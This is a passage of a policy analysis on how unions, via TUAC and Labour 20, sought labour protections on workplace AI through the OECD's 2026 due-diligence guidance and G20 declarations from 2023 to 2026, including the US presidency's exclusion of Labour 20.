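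In another of the OECD's hypothetical cases, a software company sells a surveillance system that analyses workers' messages and flags negative statements about their employer. The buyer, whose fine for union-busting has already been reported, uses the system in a warehouse and dismisses people it believes are organising a union. The OECD concludes that the software company contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the product lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. TUAC could reply that the OECD invented these cases and documented no real ones, but that is a narrower complaint than the one it made.

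Fourth, TUAC said that the OECD limited workers and other affected people to being informed and consulted, and did not mention a role for them in monitoring risks or helping decide how to reduce them. The OECD goes somewhat further than TUAC suggested. It recommends a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, "assess and monitor" how a company carries out due diligence, and it wants companies to consult affected people when devising measures against harm. But it never requires companies to get their agreement. The OECD expects early involvement to build trust among people "even when they might not agree with every choice", which assumes that the company makes the choice.

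TUAC may have had some influence on the references to unions. It had reviewed the draft, and the OECD names unions among the people to involve in each of the first four steps. However, the Guidelines already made engagement with affected people central to due diligence, and TUAC did not claim credit for the references.

The last objection, that the OECD does not acknowledge collective bargaining, is correct. The omission is odd because the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises already cover bargaining. The OECD cites the Guidelines' clause on workers' right to join a union but not the next clause, on recognising unions for collective bargaining. It also had examples to draw on. *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*, a case study from Global Deal, a partnership that works with the OECD and the ILO, describes an online resource from Public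 Services International that helps unions negotiate over AI and other digital technology. A union can still rely on the bargaining clause in a complaint, but a manager who read only the AI guidance would not learn about the clause.

### A warehouse firm buys a scheduling system

Software that organises staff is already common. Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that 42% of EU employers surveyed used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for this purpose. They point out that a system can comply with privacy rules and still impose unfair schedules or unreasonable targets.

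Suppose a multinational warehouse firm buys an AI system that forecasts orders and sets shifts. Managers tell staff about it a week before it starts. The system puts fewer people on each shift and changes shifts at a day's notice. Over the next six months, more workers get hurt, and their union complains to the national contact point.

The table shows what the union could prove using the 2026 guidance, and what more it could prove if the OECD had named unsafe pace and unpredictable hours as risks. It assumes the OECD would also have recommended a limit on pace and a minimum notice period for shifts.

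| Step | With the 2026 guidance | With named risks as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies | The firm had no AI policy, or wrote one without involving workers | Little more |
| 2. Finding risks | The firm did not assess the system, although the OECD lists managing workers as a potentially high-risk use | The firm assessed privacy and bias but ignored pace and hours |
| 3. Prevention | The firm gave workers no explanation, training or way to complain | The firm provided all three but did not limit the pace or guarantee notice |
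| 4. Checking results | The firm did not check how the system affected staff | The firm checked output but not injuries or late shift changes |
| 5. Publication | The firm did not tell workers about the risks it had found | Little more |
| 6. Remedy | The firm caused harm and refused to put it right, if the union can show that the system led to the injuries | Little more; the union would still have to show this |

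If the firm had done no due diligence, the union would have a good case whether or not the OECD had named specific risks. Named risks would help most against a firm that had done some. Such a firm could produce its privacy assessment and explain that it had given the pace of work a lower priority, as the OECD allows. The union would then have to show that the firm should have foreseen the injuries. It could use accident records from similar warehouses and the OECD's own research on pace, but this takes time and money, and the contact point might still accept the firm's explanation. If the OECD had named pace as a risk, the firm would have to explain why it had ignored that risk.

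Even with a list, the union would need evidence to rule out the possibility that injuries rose because the firm hired many inexperienced workers before Christmas. If the firm had caused a harm that was not on the list, it could cite the omission in its defence. The contact point could not order the firm to change its shifts, however strong the evidence.

The firm could not escape responsibility by blaming the software company, because it chose to use the system on its own staff. The software company may also have contributed, depending on the software's design and what the company knew about its customer, as in the OECD's union-busting case. That case shows why TUAC wanted concrete examples. If the scheduling system had also flagged union organisers, the union could point to an OECD example with nearly the same facts, but it has no such example for understaffed shifts.

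### Severe and frontier risks

The OECD does mention some severe risks. Its list of high-risk uses begins with AI that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or acquire. The guidance advises developers to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to prepare ways to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller or weaker one first. If severe harm is imminent, the developer should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

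These measures are relevant to frontier AI and would reduce some risks of losing control, but the OECD does not discuss loss of control as a catastrophe. TUAC did not ask it to, and its statement was entirely about workers, labour rights and human rights. The OECD's advice on frontier AI still supports TUAC's first objection, because it names model theft and recommends protecting the weights. The OECD could have been as specific about work schedules and recommended a minimum notice period, without making the guidance go out of date any sooner.

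### TUAC's demands in autumn 2026

TUAC continued to press for collective bargaining after the guidance came out. In an article published on 19 October, Nilsson and PierPaolo Bombardieri, who leads the Italian union confederation UIL, argued that collective agreements were already shaping the rules for AI at work. According to TUAC, they compared AI with mechanisation and electrification, when workers also had to organise to get their share.

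Collective agreements would partly solve the problem that led the OECD to avoid naming risks. An agreement can name the risks in one workplace, and the union and employer can renegotiate it when the software changes. In the warehouse, it could set a minimum notice period for shifts and require talks before any update that raises the pace. In many countries a union could enforce the agreement in court, which it cannot do with the OECD guidance.

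Aloisi and De Stefano also argue that consultation is not enough, since workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it. They want bargaining to cover the system's design and introduction. As evidence that participation helps, they cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality while keeping the productivity gains. This is good evidence for involving workers early, but the experiment concerned consultation, so it supports the OECD's approach as much as TUAC's.

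Bargaining cannot help where workers have no union, so TUAC has also asked governments to act. At an OECD ministerial meeting in Montevideo on 29 September, it called for a regional plan on AI and decent work in Latin America and the Caribbean. TUAC (2026) reports that its affiliates there want governments to ban using AI against unions and to require social dialogue and collective bargaining before employers introduce AI. The OECD would regularly review progress with the unions, using measures such as jobs lost and created and the share of workers with a collective agreement. Nearly half the region's workers are in informal jobs, without the usual legal protections. TUAC cites ILO and World Bank analysis that the jobs most exposed to automation by AI are formal ones, so automation could push more people into informal work.

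At the OECD's November policy dialogue on social protection and development, TUAC asked for stronger labour rights throughout the AI value chain. It warned that data labellers and other digital platform workers face obstacles to freedom of association, the right to form and join unions.

Much of the difficulty comes from how platforms hire people. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes platforms that hire large numbers of remote workers as independent contractors and pay them by the task, and only if the client approves the work. SOMO also cites a survey by Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, which found that workers in poorer countries had much worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client at least as well.

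Contractors like these may never meet their colleagues. In many countries, competition law can also treat self-employed people who agree on a minimum price as a cartel, so they may need a change in the law before they can bargain collectively. The OECD guidance gives them a more limited option, in which a union or campaign group could file a complaint against the AI company that buys the labelled data and argue that the company should use its contracts to improve the platform's pay and conditions.

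## How Labour 20 demands reach G20 declarations

Labour 20's access to the G20 depends on each year's host, but the order of events changed little until 2025, so unions could plan which officials to approach and when.

### The yearly cycle

The unions begin with a general statement responding to the host country's priorities. L20's *Building a just world and a sustainable planet* (2024) makes demands under each of Brazil's three priorities. It has one short passage on AI, which covers workers' rights, digital divides and personal data.

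Labour 20 then makes more detailed recommendations to labour ministers. Unions also take them to individual governments, since any G20 member can propose wording or object to it. ITUC-Africa, the ITUC's African branch, sent out the 2024 recommendations with a covering letter on behalf of 18 million workers in 52 countries.

Labour ministry officials negotiate the ministers' text in the employment working group. Union representatives attend some of its meetings, as they did in Brazil, according to the Brazilian government. Labour 20 holds its own summit near the time of the ministers' meeting and usually issues a joint statement with Business 20, the employers' group. In 2024 the two groups agreed on the importance of social dialogue, according to the International Organisation of Employers' (IOE) *B20-L20 Joint 2024 Statement to the G20* (2024). Unions can use such a statement to show governments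 that employers agree with them, but it can contain only what employers accept.

After the labour ministers adopt their text, the leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, can draw on it for the leaders' declaration at the end of the year. G20 Research Group's *Labour 20* lists a joint statement by unions and business from the 2011 Cannes summit, and union statements to labour ministers in most of the following years.

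The union summit, the most visible part of the cycle, comes late. In 2024 Labour 20 met on 23 and 24 July. The employment working group negotiated the final text of the ministers' declaration on the same two days, according to India Education Diary's *G20 Labour and Employment Ministers’ meeting finalizes the text* (2024). Unions therefore need to propose new wording months before their summit.

### India chooses a different Labour 20 in 2023

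This cycle works only if the host and the unions agree on who represents unions in Labour 20. In 2023 they disagreed when India's government insisted that the Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh (BMS), a large Indian union confederation outside the ITUC, should chair it. ITUC's *India G20 Modi government slammed* described the BMS as Hindu nationalist and close to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party. The ITUC considered the decision a breach of freedom of association because a government was choosing the unions' representative.

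A committee of ten Indian national unions had proposed the Indian National Trade Union Congress (INTUC), an ITUC affiliate, as chair. The ITUC reported that the other nine supported INTUC, although most of them did not belong to the ITUC, so the dispute was about more than the ITUC trying to keep the post for one of its affiliates. But INTUC also has political ties, and Madhyamam's *10 trade unions boycott G-20 labour meet* describes it as backed by Congress, the main opposition party.

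In Organiser (2023), a Hindu nationalist weekly, the BMS said it had received the chair "as per norms" because it was India's largest and most responsible union, and that it had invited all the central unions to join the Labour 20 secretariat. It did not cite a written rule. The ITUC relied on past practice, pointing out that even China and Saudi Arabia, which have no independent unions, had accepted its role when they hosted the G20.

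*Labour 20 Engagement Group* (2023), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, PIB, confirms that the BMS had "been appointed chair". *Participation of Trade Unions in L20 Meetings* (2023), from India's Ministry of Labour & Employment, records a minister telling parliament that some central unions had expressed concern. The minister replied only that consultations with unions and employers always ensured that the central unions were represented.

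It is harder to establish who took part. Madhyamam reported that ten unions boycotted the meeting, whereas PIB listed INTUC, under a slightly wrong name, among the unions at the Labour 20 summit in Patna in June. The host's side also gave conflicting figures for an earlier meeting in Amritsar. PIB counted delegates from 20 countries, while the BMS counted participants from ten, including those who joined online, so these figures are poor evidence of how representative the meetings were.

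The ITUC and TUAC responded by holding their own Labour 20 summit online. TUAC's *G20 India* (2023) lists the labour ministers of Argentina and Brazil, a senior American labour official, the European commissioner for jobs and the head of the ILO among the speakers. India kept the ITUC and TUAC out of the labour ministers' meeting in Indore, but other governments still listened to them. The G20 Research Group's list for 2023 still favours the host because it contains only the Patna statement, though the group describes the list as incomplete.

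Neither side paid much attention to AI in 2023. The BMS summit concentrated on social security, women's work, migration and skills, and the ITUC's summary of its key demands did not mention AI. But the year offers a rough test of how much the ITUC's presence matters. The G20 (2023) labour ministers, meeting in Indore without the ITUC, recognised that gig and platform workers often had "inadequate access to labour rights" and gaps in their social protection. The ITUC could have welcomed this wording.

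Other actors could account for the wording. The Indian presidency had selected platform work as a priority, according to India's Ministry of Labour & Employment (2023). A brief from T20 Brasil, the Brazilian think-tank group, traces the subject back through the presidencies of Indonesia and Italy to Saudi Arabia in 2020. National unions may also have lobbied their own ministers before Indore. Even so, sympathetic language on digital work can get into a G20 text while the host is excluding the main union bodies.

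### What Brazil's ministers and leaders accepted in 2024

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, is a former union leader, and his government worked with the ITUC and TUAC again. The ITUC said in September 2023 that it was already discussing the next year's agenda with Brazil's unions and government. Labour minister Luiz Marinho and Brazil's sherpa, Mauricio Lyrio, spoke at Labour 20's first meeting under Brazil's G20 presidency, where Lyrio called Labour 20's contribution "absolutely crucial", according to the Euro-Mediterranean Economists Association.

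In L20's *Fighting Poverty and Inequalities in the World of Work* (2024), the unions asked labour ministers for rights-based regulation of AI and algorithmic management that went "beyond ethical guidelines or codes of conduct". They also wanted a right to negotiate over the introduction of AI and its effects on job security, safety and pay.

Ministers adopted the G20 (2024) labour declaration in Fortaleza on 26 July. The table compares the unions' written recommendations with that declaration and with the AI section of the G20 leaders' declaration, issued in Rio de Janeiro in November.

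| Labour 20 recommendations | Labour ministers, July | Leaders' AI section, November |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI and algorithmic management, going beyond guidelines | Promise guidelines on AI and automation at work; leave the problems of algorithmic management to social dialogue | Welcome the planned guidelines; do not name algorithmic management |
| Keep humans in control | List weak human oversight and review among the challenges to decent work | Call for "appropriate human oversight" of AI generally |
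| Reduce surveillance | Recognise surveillance and heavier workloads as risks | Mention privacy and data protection, but not surveillance |
| Avoid discrimination | Recognise possible bias in hiring, allocation of work, earnings and promotion | Mention bias generally |
| Guarantee a right to negotiate over AI at work | Encourage companies to use social dialogue and "other forms of consultation" | Repeat the ministers' sentence |
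| Nothing specific on AI supply chains | Promise to work towards protecting workers in them, particularly people who curate training data | Nothing |

The ministers recognised most of the problems the unions had described but chose weaker remedies. They promised guidelines, which the unions had already said would not be enough. They also encouraged consultation, although the unions had asked for a right to negotiate.

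In November the leaders copied the ministers' statement that technology works best when employers take account of workers' observations and feedback. They also welcomed the decision to write guidelines. The unions' work with labour ministers could therefore affect what presidents and prime ministers signed four months later. But the leaders left out algorithmic management and AI supply chains, the most specific labour subjects in the July text. Elsewhere they committed to promoting collective bargaining but did not apply this to AI.

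TUAC's *G20 Brazil* (2024) welcomed the leaders' attention to labour and inequality but called for concrete action. The guidelines were the only concrete action expected on AI.

### Whether the unions produced the Brazilian wording

The unions made their main demands in time for the ministers' July meeting. Their recommendations cite an ILO decision of March 2024, so they finished them after that. They had also been in contact with the Brazilian government for months and may have made the same points privately much earlier.

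However, Brazil had chosen the subject before the unions submitted their recommendations. The G20's *Employment Working Group Issue Note* set out Brazil's priorities and expected results for the negotiators. According to the Brazilian government, one of the four priorities was technology as a way to improve everyone's quality of life. The ministers used almost the same words as the heading for their passage on AI. Labour 20 had welcomed Brazil's priorities in its recommendations, so it was partly responding to the host's agenda.

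The shared wording on algorithmic management supports the unions' case, especially since ministers linked the problem to social dialogue, but the wording on AI supply chains does not. In a July 2024 statement published by Scoop, the ITUC listed AI supply chains among the subjects on which ministers had responded to the Labour 20 summit. But the phrase does not appear in Labour 20's recommendations to the ministers. Unions may have raised the subject in person, or they may have taken the phrase from the ministers, since Labour 20 used it in quotation marks in its recommendations a year later.

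In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Brazil's G20 website, Blanchet (2024) claimed that unions and other engagement groups had influenced the leaders' declaration. Blanchet, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, wrote that proposals such as guidelines for AI at work had "eventually" entered the text.

Blanchet's account does not settle the matter because it does not identify who proposed the guidelines or when a negotiator accepted them. The article's main example of public participation is a debate held alongside the leaders' meeting in November, after the labour ministers had already promised the guidelines. Blanchet also says the leaders required collective negotiation when employers introduce AI, but they only encouraged social dialogue and consultation.

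Academics and the ILO were interested in the same questions. In another article for the website, Blanchet urged the employment working group to take a position on responsible AI, citing European regulation and the ILO's upcoming negotiations on platform work. Ministers mentioned those negotiations in the same paragraph as the guidelines, which they intended to base on the G20 AI Principles and a UNESCO recommendation.

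The ministers probably discussed AI at work in such detail mainly because the Brazilian government wanted a declaration on the subject and, as host, had the authority to put it on the agenda. The ILO gave ministers an existing process to refer to. The unions may well have strengthened the passages on algorithmic management and social dialogue, or helped Brazil to defend them against other governments. Because Brazil largely agreed with the unions, the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

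### The engagement groups' declaration at São Luís

Between the Fortaleza and Rio meetings, Labour 20 joined groups representing civil society, think tanks and women in a statement entirely about AI. C20, L20, T20 and W20's *São Luís Declaration* (2024), dated 10 September, went further on labour than the governments did at either meeting. It described the work behind AI, such as data labelling, as often "extremely precarious" and called for fair pay. The groups also wanted guaranteed collective bargaining, shorter working hours without a pay cut, and a role for workers in making and monitoring public policy on AI.

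Beyond the workplace, the groups wanted developers and companies deploying AI to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced models. Companies would also have to disclose human rights assessments for high-risk uses, give qualified researchers access to data and accept external audits. The groups also asked the G20 to support a UN scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and based in a Global South country.

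Some of these measures could help governments manage frontier AI, and the groups cited the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit among several international initiatives. But they justified the measures on grounds of transparency, human rights and unequal power between countries, and did not discuss loss of control or AI causing mass death. The G7 had already included reporting on advanced models in its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for developers, which the São Luís groups also cited.

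Few of these demands appear in the leaders' AI section. The leaders recognised the UN's role and promised further discussions on international governance, with developing countries included. They did not mention the scientific panel, public reporting on advanced models, data labellers or shorter hours. Brazil, India and South Africa would probably have wanted a larger role for developing countries anyway, so the match on that point is weak evidence of the engagement groups' influence.

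### What Labour 20 asked of South Africa in 2025

Labour 20 developed its position on AI further under South Africa's presidency. It addressed the G20 as a whole in L20's *Fostering Solidarity, Equality and Sustainability through a New Social Contract* (2025) and sent a longer statement to labour ministers. In the longer statement, L20 (2025) named these risks from AI and the algorithms used with it:

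- harm to jobs, rights, security and privacy;
- monitoring and surveillance through algorithmic management, in many cases using data collected without workers' consent and in breach of existing rules;
- violations of fundamental rights at work by algorithms and high-risk AI systems;
- harm to workers throughout the AI supply chain, including designers, engineers, data labellers and content moderators;
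- biased decisions on social security benefits, which could increase discrimination and inequality;
- stronger imbalances of power and a repetition of "colonial patterns of resource extraction" through digital platforms.

The statement to the whole G20 repeated the concern about jobs, rights, privacy and security, and added one about AI's environmental impact. Neither statement mentioned catastrophic AI risk, but Labour 20 did raise another catastrophic danger in its statement to the whole G20. It marked the 80th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by urging governments to work towards a universal ban on nuclear weapons.

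Unions demanded stricter remedies for AI than in 2024. They wanted a person with real authority to be able to override automated decisions, and an end to the use of systems that violated fundamental rights at work. Both demands concern human control of systems that employers can already switch off.

Union leaders met in George on 28 and 29 July, immediately before the labour ministers. AI was one of many subjects, alongside trade conflicts, debt, taxation and the war in Gaza. In the summit communiqué, L20 (2025) asked for proactive regulation, access to digital infrastructure, lifelong learning and safeguards against displacement. The details are in the longer statement.

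### What the labour ministers gave in return

The G20 (2025) Fancourt labour declaration, adopted on 31 July, contains much less on AI than the Fortaleza text. Ministers wrote about digital technology mainly as a way to deliver social protection, and mentioned AI by name only when citing the G20 AI Principles. The declaration does not cover algorithmic management, workplace surveillance or AI supply chains.

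Ministers noted that new technologies could exclude vulnerable people from social protection, which is close to Labour 20's warning about biased benefit decisions. They did not adopt the specific safeguards Labour 20 had proposed, which included human oversight and a quick way to appeal. Unions also wanted G20 governments to work for a binding ILO convention on platform work, with an accompanying recommendation. Ministers took note of the ILO's discussions.

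The Fancourt Declaration also did not mention the guidelines on workplace AI that labour ministers had promised in Fortaleza. The ministers reaffirmed earlier presidencies' commitments in general terms, so a union could argue that the promise still stood. But they set no date for the guidelines and assigned nobody to write them.

Unions had about as much access in South Africa as in Brazil, and their demands on AI were more detailed, but the 2025 text was weaker. The host's choice of subjects probably mattered more than access or preparation. Ministers made most of their new commitments on two of South Africa's four employment priorities, young people's jobs and equality for women.

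Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Labour in the G20* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the George meetings as a whole, describing labour as "welcomed but offered little". The foundation is close to Germany's Social Democrats and sympathetic to unions. According to the paper, unions demanded job-creation targets, dates for ratifying ILO standards and a global social protection fund, but mainly received targets for young people and women.

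The foundation wrongly reported that ministers had promised to cut the gender pay gap by 25% by 2030. They had only encouraged countries to work towards a 15% cut by 2035, and this weaker commitment strengthens the foundation's verdict. The youth target was also modest, since a country where 10% of people aged 15 to 29 were outside work, education and training would meet it by reducing that share to 9.5%.

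Even a sympathetic host needs other governments to agree, so Labour 20 could not have removed every obstacle by lobbying South Africa harder. The foundation reported difficult negotiations over gender, and said that the United States, which was next to hold the presidency, was unwilling to endorse even a joint declaration by labour ministries.

### The separate discussions on AI

South Africa also set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. This created a further problem for unions, whose established contacts were with labour ministries and employment officials. On 27 September 2025, unions, researchers and think tanks met to discuss digital change. The meeting's *Outcomes Statement* (T20 and L20, 2025) concluded that labour perspectives "remain largely unrepresented" in the G20's work on AI and digitalisation.

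The participants had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but they also proposed ways to address the problem. They wanted a joint Labour 20 and think-tank working group on AI and labour rights, and shared research on how AI affects workers, particularly in Africa. They asked for workers to benefit from productivity gains through better conditions and shorter hours, and for companies to pay for retraining and for harm such as redundancies. They also considered large-scale job losses from AI an urgent problem and said these losses had already begun.

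They intended to send these results directly to the G20's digital and employment working groups. By then, little time remained to change anything that year. The labour ministers had finished their declaration in July. The digital working group's chair issued a statement on 29 September, two days after the meeting, and the AI task force followed a day later.

The task force's text supports the complaint that labour had little part in the AI discussions. In G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the South African chair thanked Business 20, the think-tank group T20 and the media group M20 for taking up AI, but did not thank Labour 20, which had held a joint meeting on the subject with T20 three days earlier. Labour 20 may have sent comments that the chair did not acknowledge. The ILO was among the organisations thanked for their expertise, so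 the task force had a source of advice on work.

The task force's statement mainly covered data governance, AI in public services, scientific research, false information, local languages and AI development in Africa. It discussed skills only for civil servants and the people needed to develop AI, and it did not address workplace surveillance or bargaining. It was a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a declaration that all the members negotiate and adopt.

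In Johannesburg on 22 November, G20 leaders welcomed the task force's work. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) summarises the declaration's AI section, which again called for human oversight, fairness, privacy and protection of human rights. The summary covers a UNESCO facility to help countries with AI policy and a voluntary programme to give African countries more computing power, skills and data, but contains nothing on workers or unions. The leaders also recalled their Rio declaration, in which they had welcomed the planned guidelines on AI at work. Labour ministers had promised those guidelines sixteen months earlier, and this general reference to Rio gave unions little to help them press for the guidelines.

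## The G20 without Labour 20 in 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. It convened no employment working group and did not recognise Labour 20. Unions therefore lost both their own standing at the G20 and the negotiations in which labour officials had drafted texts on work.

### Why the US wanted a smaller G20

On its first day as host, the US government promised to return the G20 to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity" (US State Department, *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20*, 2025). It chose three themes: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced four working groups in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025). *The G20*, a guide from SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute, lists them as Trade; Growth and Deregulation;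 Innovation; and Energy Abundance. South Africa had run 22 working groups and three task forces the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Rubio complained that South Africa had built its presidency around climate change, diversity and aid, which in his view had nothing to do with economic growth. He also accused it of ignoring American objections to joint texts, and announced that the US would not invite it in 2026. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent objected to the number of participants, saying "the G20 has become the G100". *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (2025), an article James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations shared with Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, reports this remark. Lindsay thought the administration might be right that the G20 had to concentrate on core economic issues to stay relevant.

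In a review of the G20's first twenty years, published by the South African Presidency (2025), members strongly supported cutting the number of workstreams, but employment was among the subjects they most often named as worth keeping. The review therefore supports the American case for fewer groups, but not the decision to drop the employment group.

In July 2025, American sources described a plan to keep only the leaders' summit and the finance meetings, according to Creamer Media's *US eyes back to basics revamp of G20* (2025). The administration later made room for energy, trade and technology but not employment, so leaving it out was not an automatic result of making the G20 smaller. Neither Rubio nor the State Department mentioned unions or explained why a growth programme should leave out jobs policy.

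The G20 still discussed some labour issues. Trade ministers meeting in Milwaukee considered a statement on forced labour in supply chains but could not agree on it, according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*.

### Who else lost their place

Kemal Ozkan, IndustriALL's assistant general secretary, said that leaving out Labour 20 was "not an oversight" and showed whose interests the presidency served. But other groups lost their official role too. Brookings' *Informal T20* (2026) describes how American think tanks organised their own meetings because the G20 had no formal think-tank group that year.

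Even Business 20 lost its usual role of leading business involvement in the G20. The White House asked the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, to take over, according to Fox Business' *Business Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20*. Officials called the old arrangement "cumbersome" and "bureaucratic". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *B20 USA 2026* (2026) shows that Business 20 still held a summit in Washington.

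Business kept its access to the G20, but not through Business 20. Ozkan claimed in *Who runs the world?* that "only the Business 20 remains at the table", though he may have written this before the White House announced its choice. The Roundtable planned to bring more than 120 of its members and at least one chief executive from each G20 economy to the summit venue on 12 December, two days before the leaders' meeting. It also planned events alongside the finance ministers' meeting. A general dislike of engagement groups could explain why Labour 20 lost its status, but not why the White House found a new channel for employers and none for unions.

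The exclusion of South Africa probably made matters worse for unions, because it kept out the government with the strongest reason to defend the labour commitments of 2025. It also broke the arrangement in which the previous, current and next hosts normally work together to keep some continuity between presidencies. The Lowy Institute warns that this break could leave the G20 more dependent on the current host's preferences.

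### What Labour 20 did instead

Labour 20 continued to meet without recognition. According to TUAC, union leaders met online in early February and then held an event on inequality with the labour ministers of Brazil and Spain, South Africa's G20 sherpa and the ILO. Unions could therefore still talk to some G20 governments, but not in a meeting that would produce a G20 text.

In March, Labour 20 issued its statement to G20 governments, calling for fair wages, stronger collective bargaining, universal social protection, fair taxation and a just transition to renewable energy. The only demand on AI in TUAC's summary is for "people-centred digitalisation" with strong rules on AI and other technology. The unions were much more specific in 2025, probably in part because they could send detailed wording to an employment working group that year.

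The unions' main objection to the American agenda was deregulation. According to IndustriALL, the statement described deregulation as a cover for making government serve a small elite instead of all people. Labour 7 made a similar argument about AI a month later, telling the G7 that the economic model behind AI was widening inequality and adding to the pressure for lower social and environmental standards (L7, 2026).

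Liz Shuler said Labour 20 would work to uphold the commitments G20 governments had already made. IndustriALL described a "counter-agenda" of public campaigns, alliances and contact with future G20 hosts, starting with the United Kingdom in 2027. Relying on existing commitments has a weakness on AI, because the guidelines on workplace AI promised in 2024 still had no deadline.

### What the September texts promise workers

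G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September issued several texts on AI. The main one, the G20 (2026) Innovation Ministerial Statement, has six parts, one of which is on skills. Ministers said they would support retraining, apprenticeships and AI education, and prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions". They also said the benefits of innovation would be "widely shared" and referred to "high-quality jobs for all our peoples".

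Ministers presented the effect of AI on workers almost entirely as a need for new skills. They offered no income support to people who lose their jobs, and did not discuss surveillance or the pace of work. They wanted to develop skills through partnerships between governments, companies, and research and educational institutions. Their statement does not mention unions, collective bargaining or social dialogue.

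Unions could still make some use of the ministers' statement. Ministers promised respect for "fundamental freedoms", which a union could argue include the freedom to organise. They also acknowledged the G20 AI Principles, which cover labour rights, although ministers in 2019 had gone further and said they supported them. The 2026 ministers left each country to make its own policies on new technology, so their statement does not prevent a government from requiring employers to negotiate over AI.

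The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a pledge for companies and institutions, with a blank space for the signatory's name. The signatory promises "to put workers at the heart of this AI-driven transformation", to invest voluntarily in training and to seek to expand hiring. The Compact sets no amount of money, number of workers or deadline, and it doesn't require the signatory to report what it has done. A bank that signed could train a hundred programmers and replace half its call-centre staff in the same year without breaking the pledge. Like the ministers' statement, the Compact doesn't mention unions, bargaining or social dialogue.

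Signatories also support the AI Prosperity Objectives, nine aims in which the G20 (2026) ministers came somewhat closer to union demands. One aim includes "employer-paid training", and another is to promote "clear communication regarding the deployment of AI in the workplace". Both are voluntary, and the second falls well short of the duty to consult and negotiate that TUAC wants. An employer could meet it by emailing workers about a new scheduling system after signing the contract.

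The wording on employer-paid training matches a TUAC demand, even though the host had excluded Labour 20 that year. Some unions may have persuaded their governments to propose the idea, but it is common enough that ministers could easily have included it without union influence.

### How the texts treat safety

The word "safety" appears once in the Innovation Ministerial Statement, in a passage on using AI to compare test data and reduce duplicate testing. Elsewhere ministers called for "secure and trustworthy" AI. They briefly mentioned secure testing under real conditions and protecting people from risks, but did not mention human oversight, loss of control or catastrophic AI risk. The Compact contains no safety commitments but endorses "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to introducing AI.

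Ministers also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Consumer choice is a poor safeguard against both workplace harms and dangerous misuse. When a warehouse buys scheduling software, the customer is the employer, and the workers whose pace it sets have no say in the purchase. A customer who is happy with a chatbot cannot tell whether the same model could help someone else design a pathogen.

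Several technology executives attended the meeting, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. He told ministers to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than "theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. This rule would exclude most measures against catastrophic AI risk, because they aim to prevent harm that has not yet happened. It would still cover injuries and unfair dismissals that software has already caused.

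At the same meeting, ministers adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to govern it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles also call on governments to work more closely with companies on vetting new technologies and to consider the downsides of delaying them. This approach may matter less to unions than their opposition to deregulation suggests, because most of what TUAC wants from governments on AI at work is labour law, which existing labour inspectors and courts could enforce. It is a greater obstacle to rules on frontier AI, for which many countries have no existing regulator.

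### What the missing words can show

The change from 2025 is smaller than the unions' loss of access might suggest. South Africa's AI task force recognised the need for "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI in the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), and the leaders called for human oversight in their own text, but neither text dealt with bargaining over AI. The Chapel Hill texts contain less on safety and considerably more on training workers.

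It is impossible to tell how much of this difference is due to the exclusion of Labour 20, because the US changed the agenda at the same time. A recognised Labour 20 would still have had no employment working group to lobby, and it had played little part in the G20's AI discussions even under a friendly host. The US might have blocked stronger labour wording in any case.

India's presidency in 2023 is a rough comparison. Labour ministers still met that year, without the ITUC and TUAC, and adopted sympathetic wording on platform work. In 2026 unions lost both their place and the working group, and the AI texts did not address labour rights. This suggests that a meeting of labour officials affects the final wording more than formal recognition of Labour 20 does. However, two years under very different governments are weak evidence, and unions may need recognition for other reasons, such as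 being able to question ministers in public.

### The Miami summit and the British presidency

G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to President Trump's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts think AI may be a major topic. The United States plans to present the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption. The leaders' negotiators will hold their last meeting on 11 and 12 December (T20, 2026), which overlaps with the Business Roundtable's event for chief executives.

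The leaders may not spend much time on the text. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the US had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. On 3 December, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reported that the heads of international organisations were not on the guest list. If this includes the ILO, the summit will also lack the organisation that has most often brought labour standards into G20 discussions.

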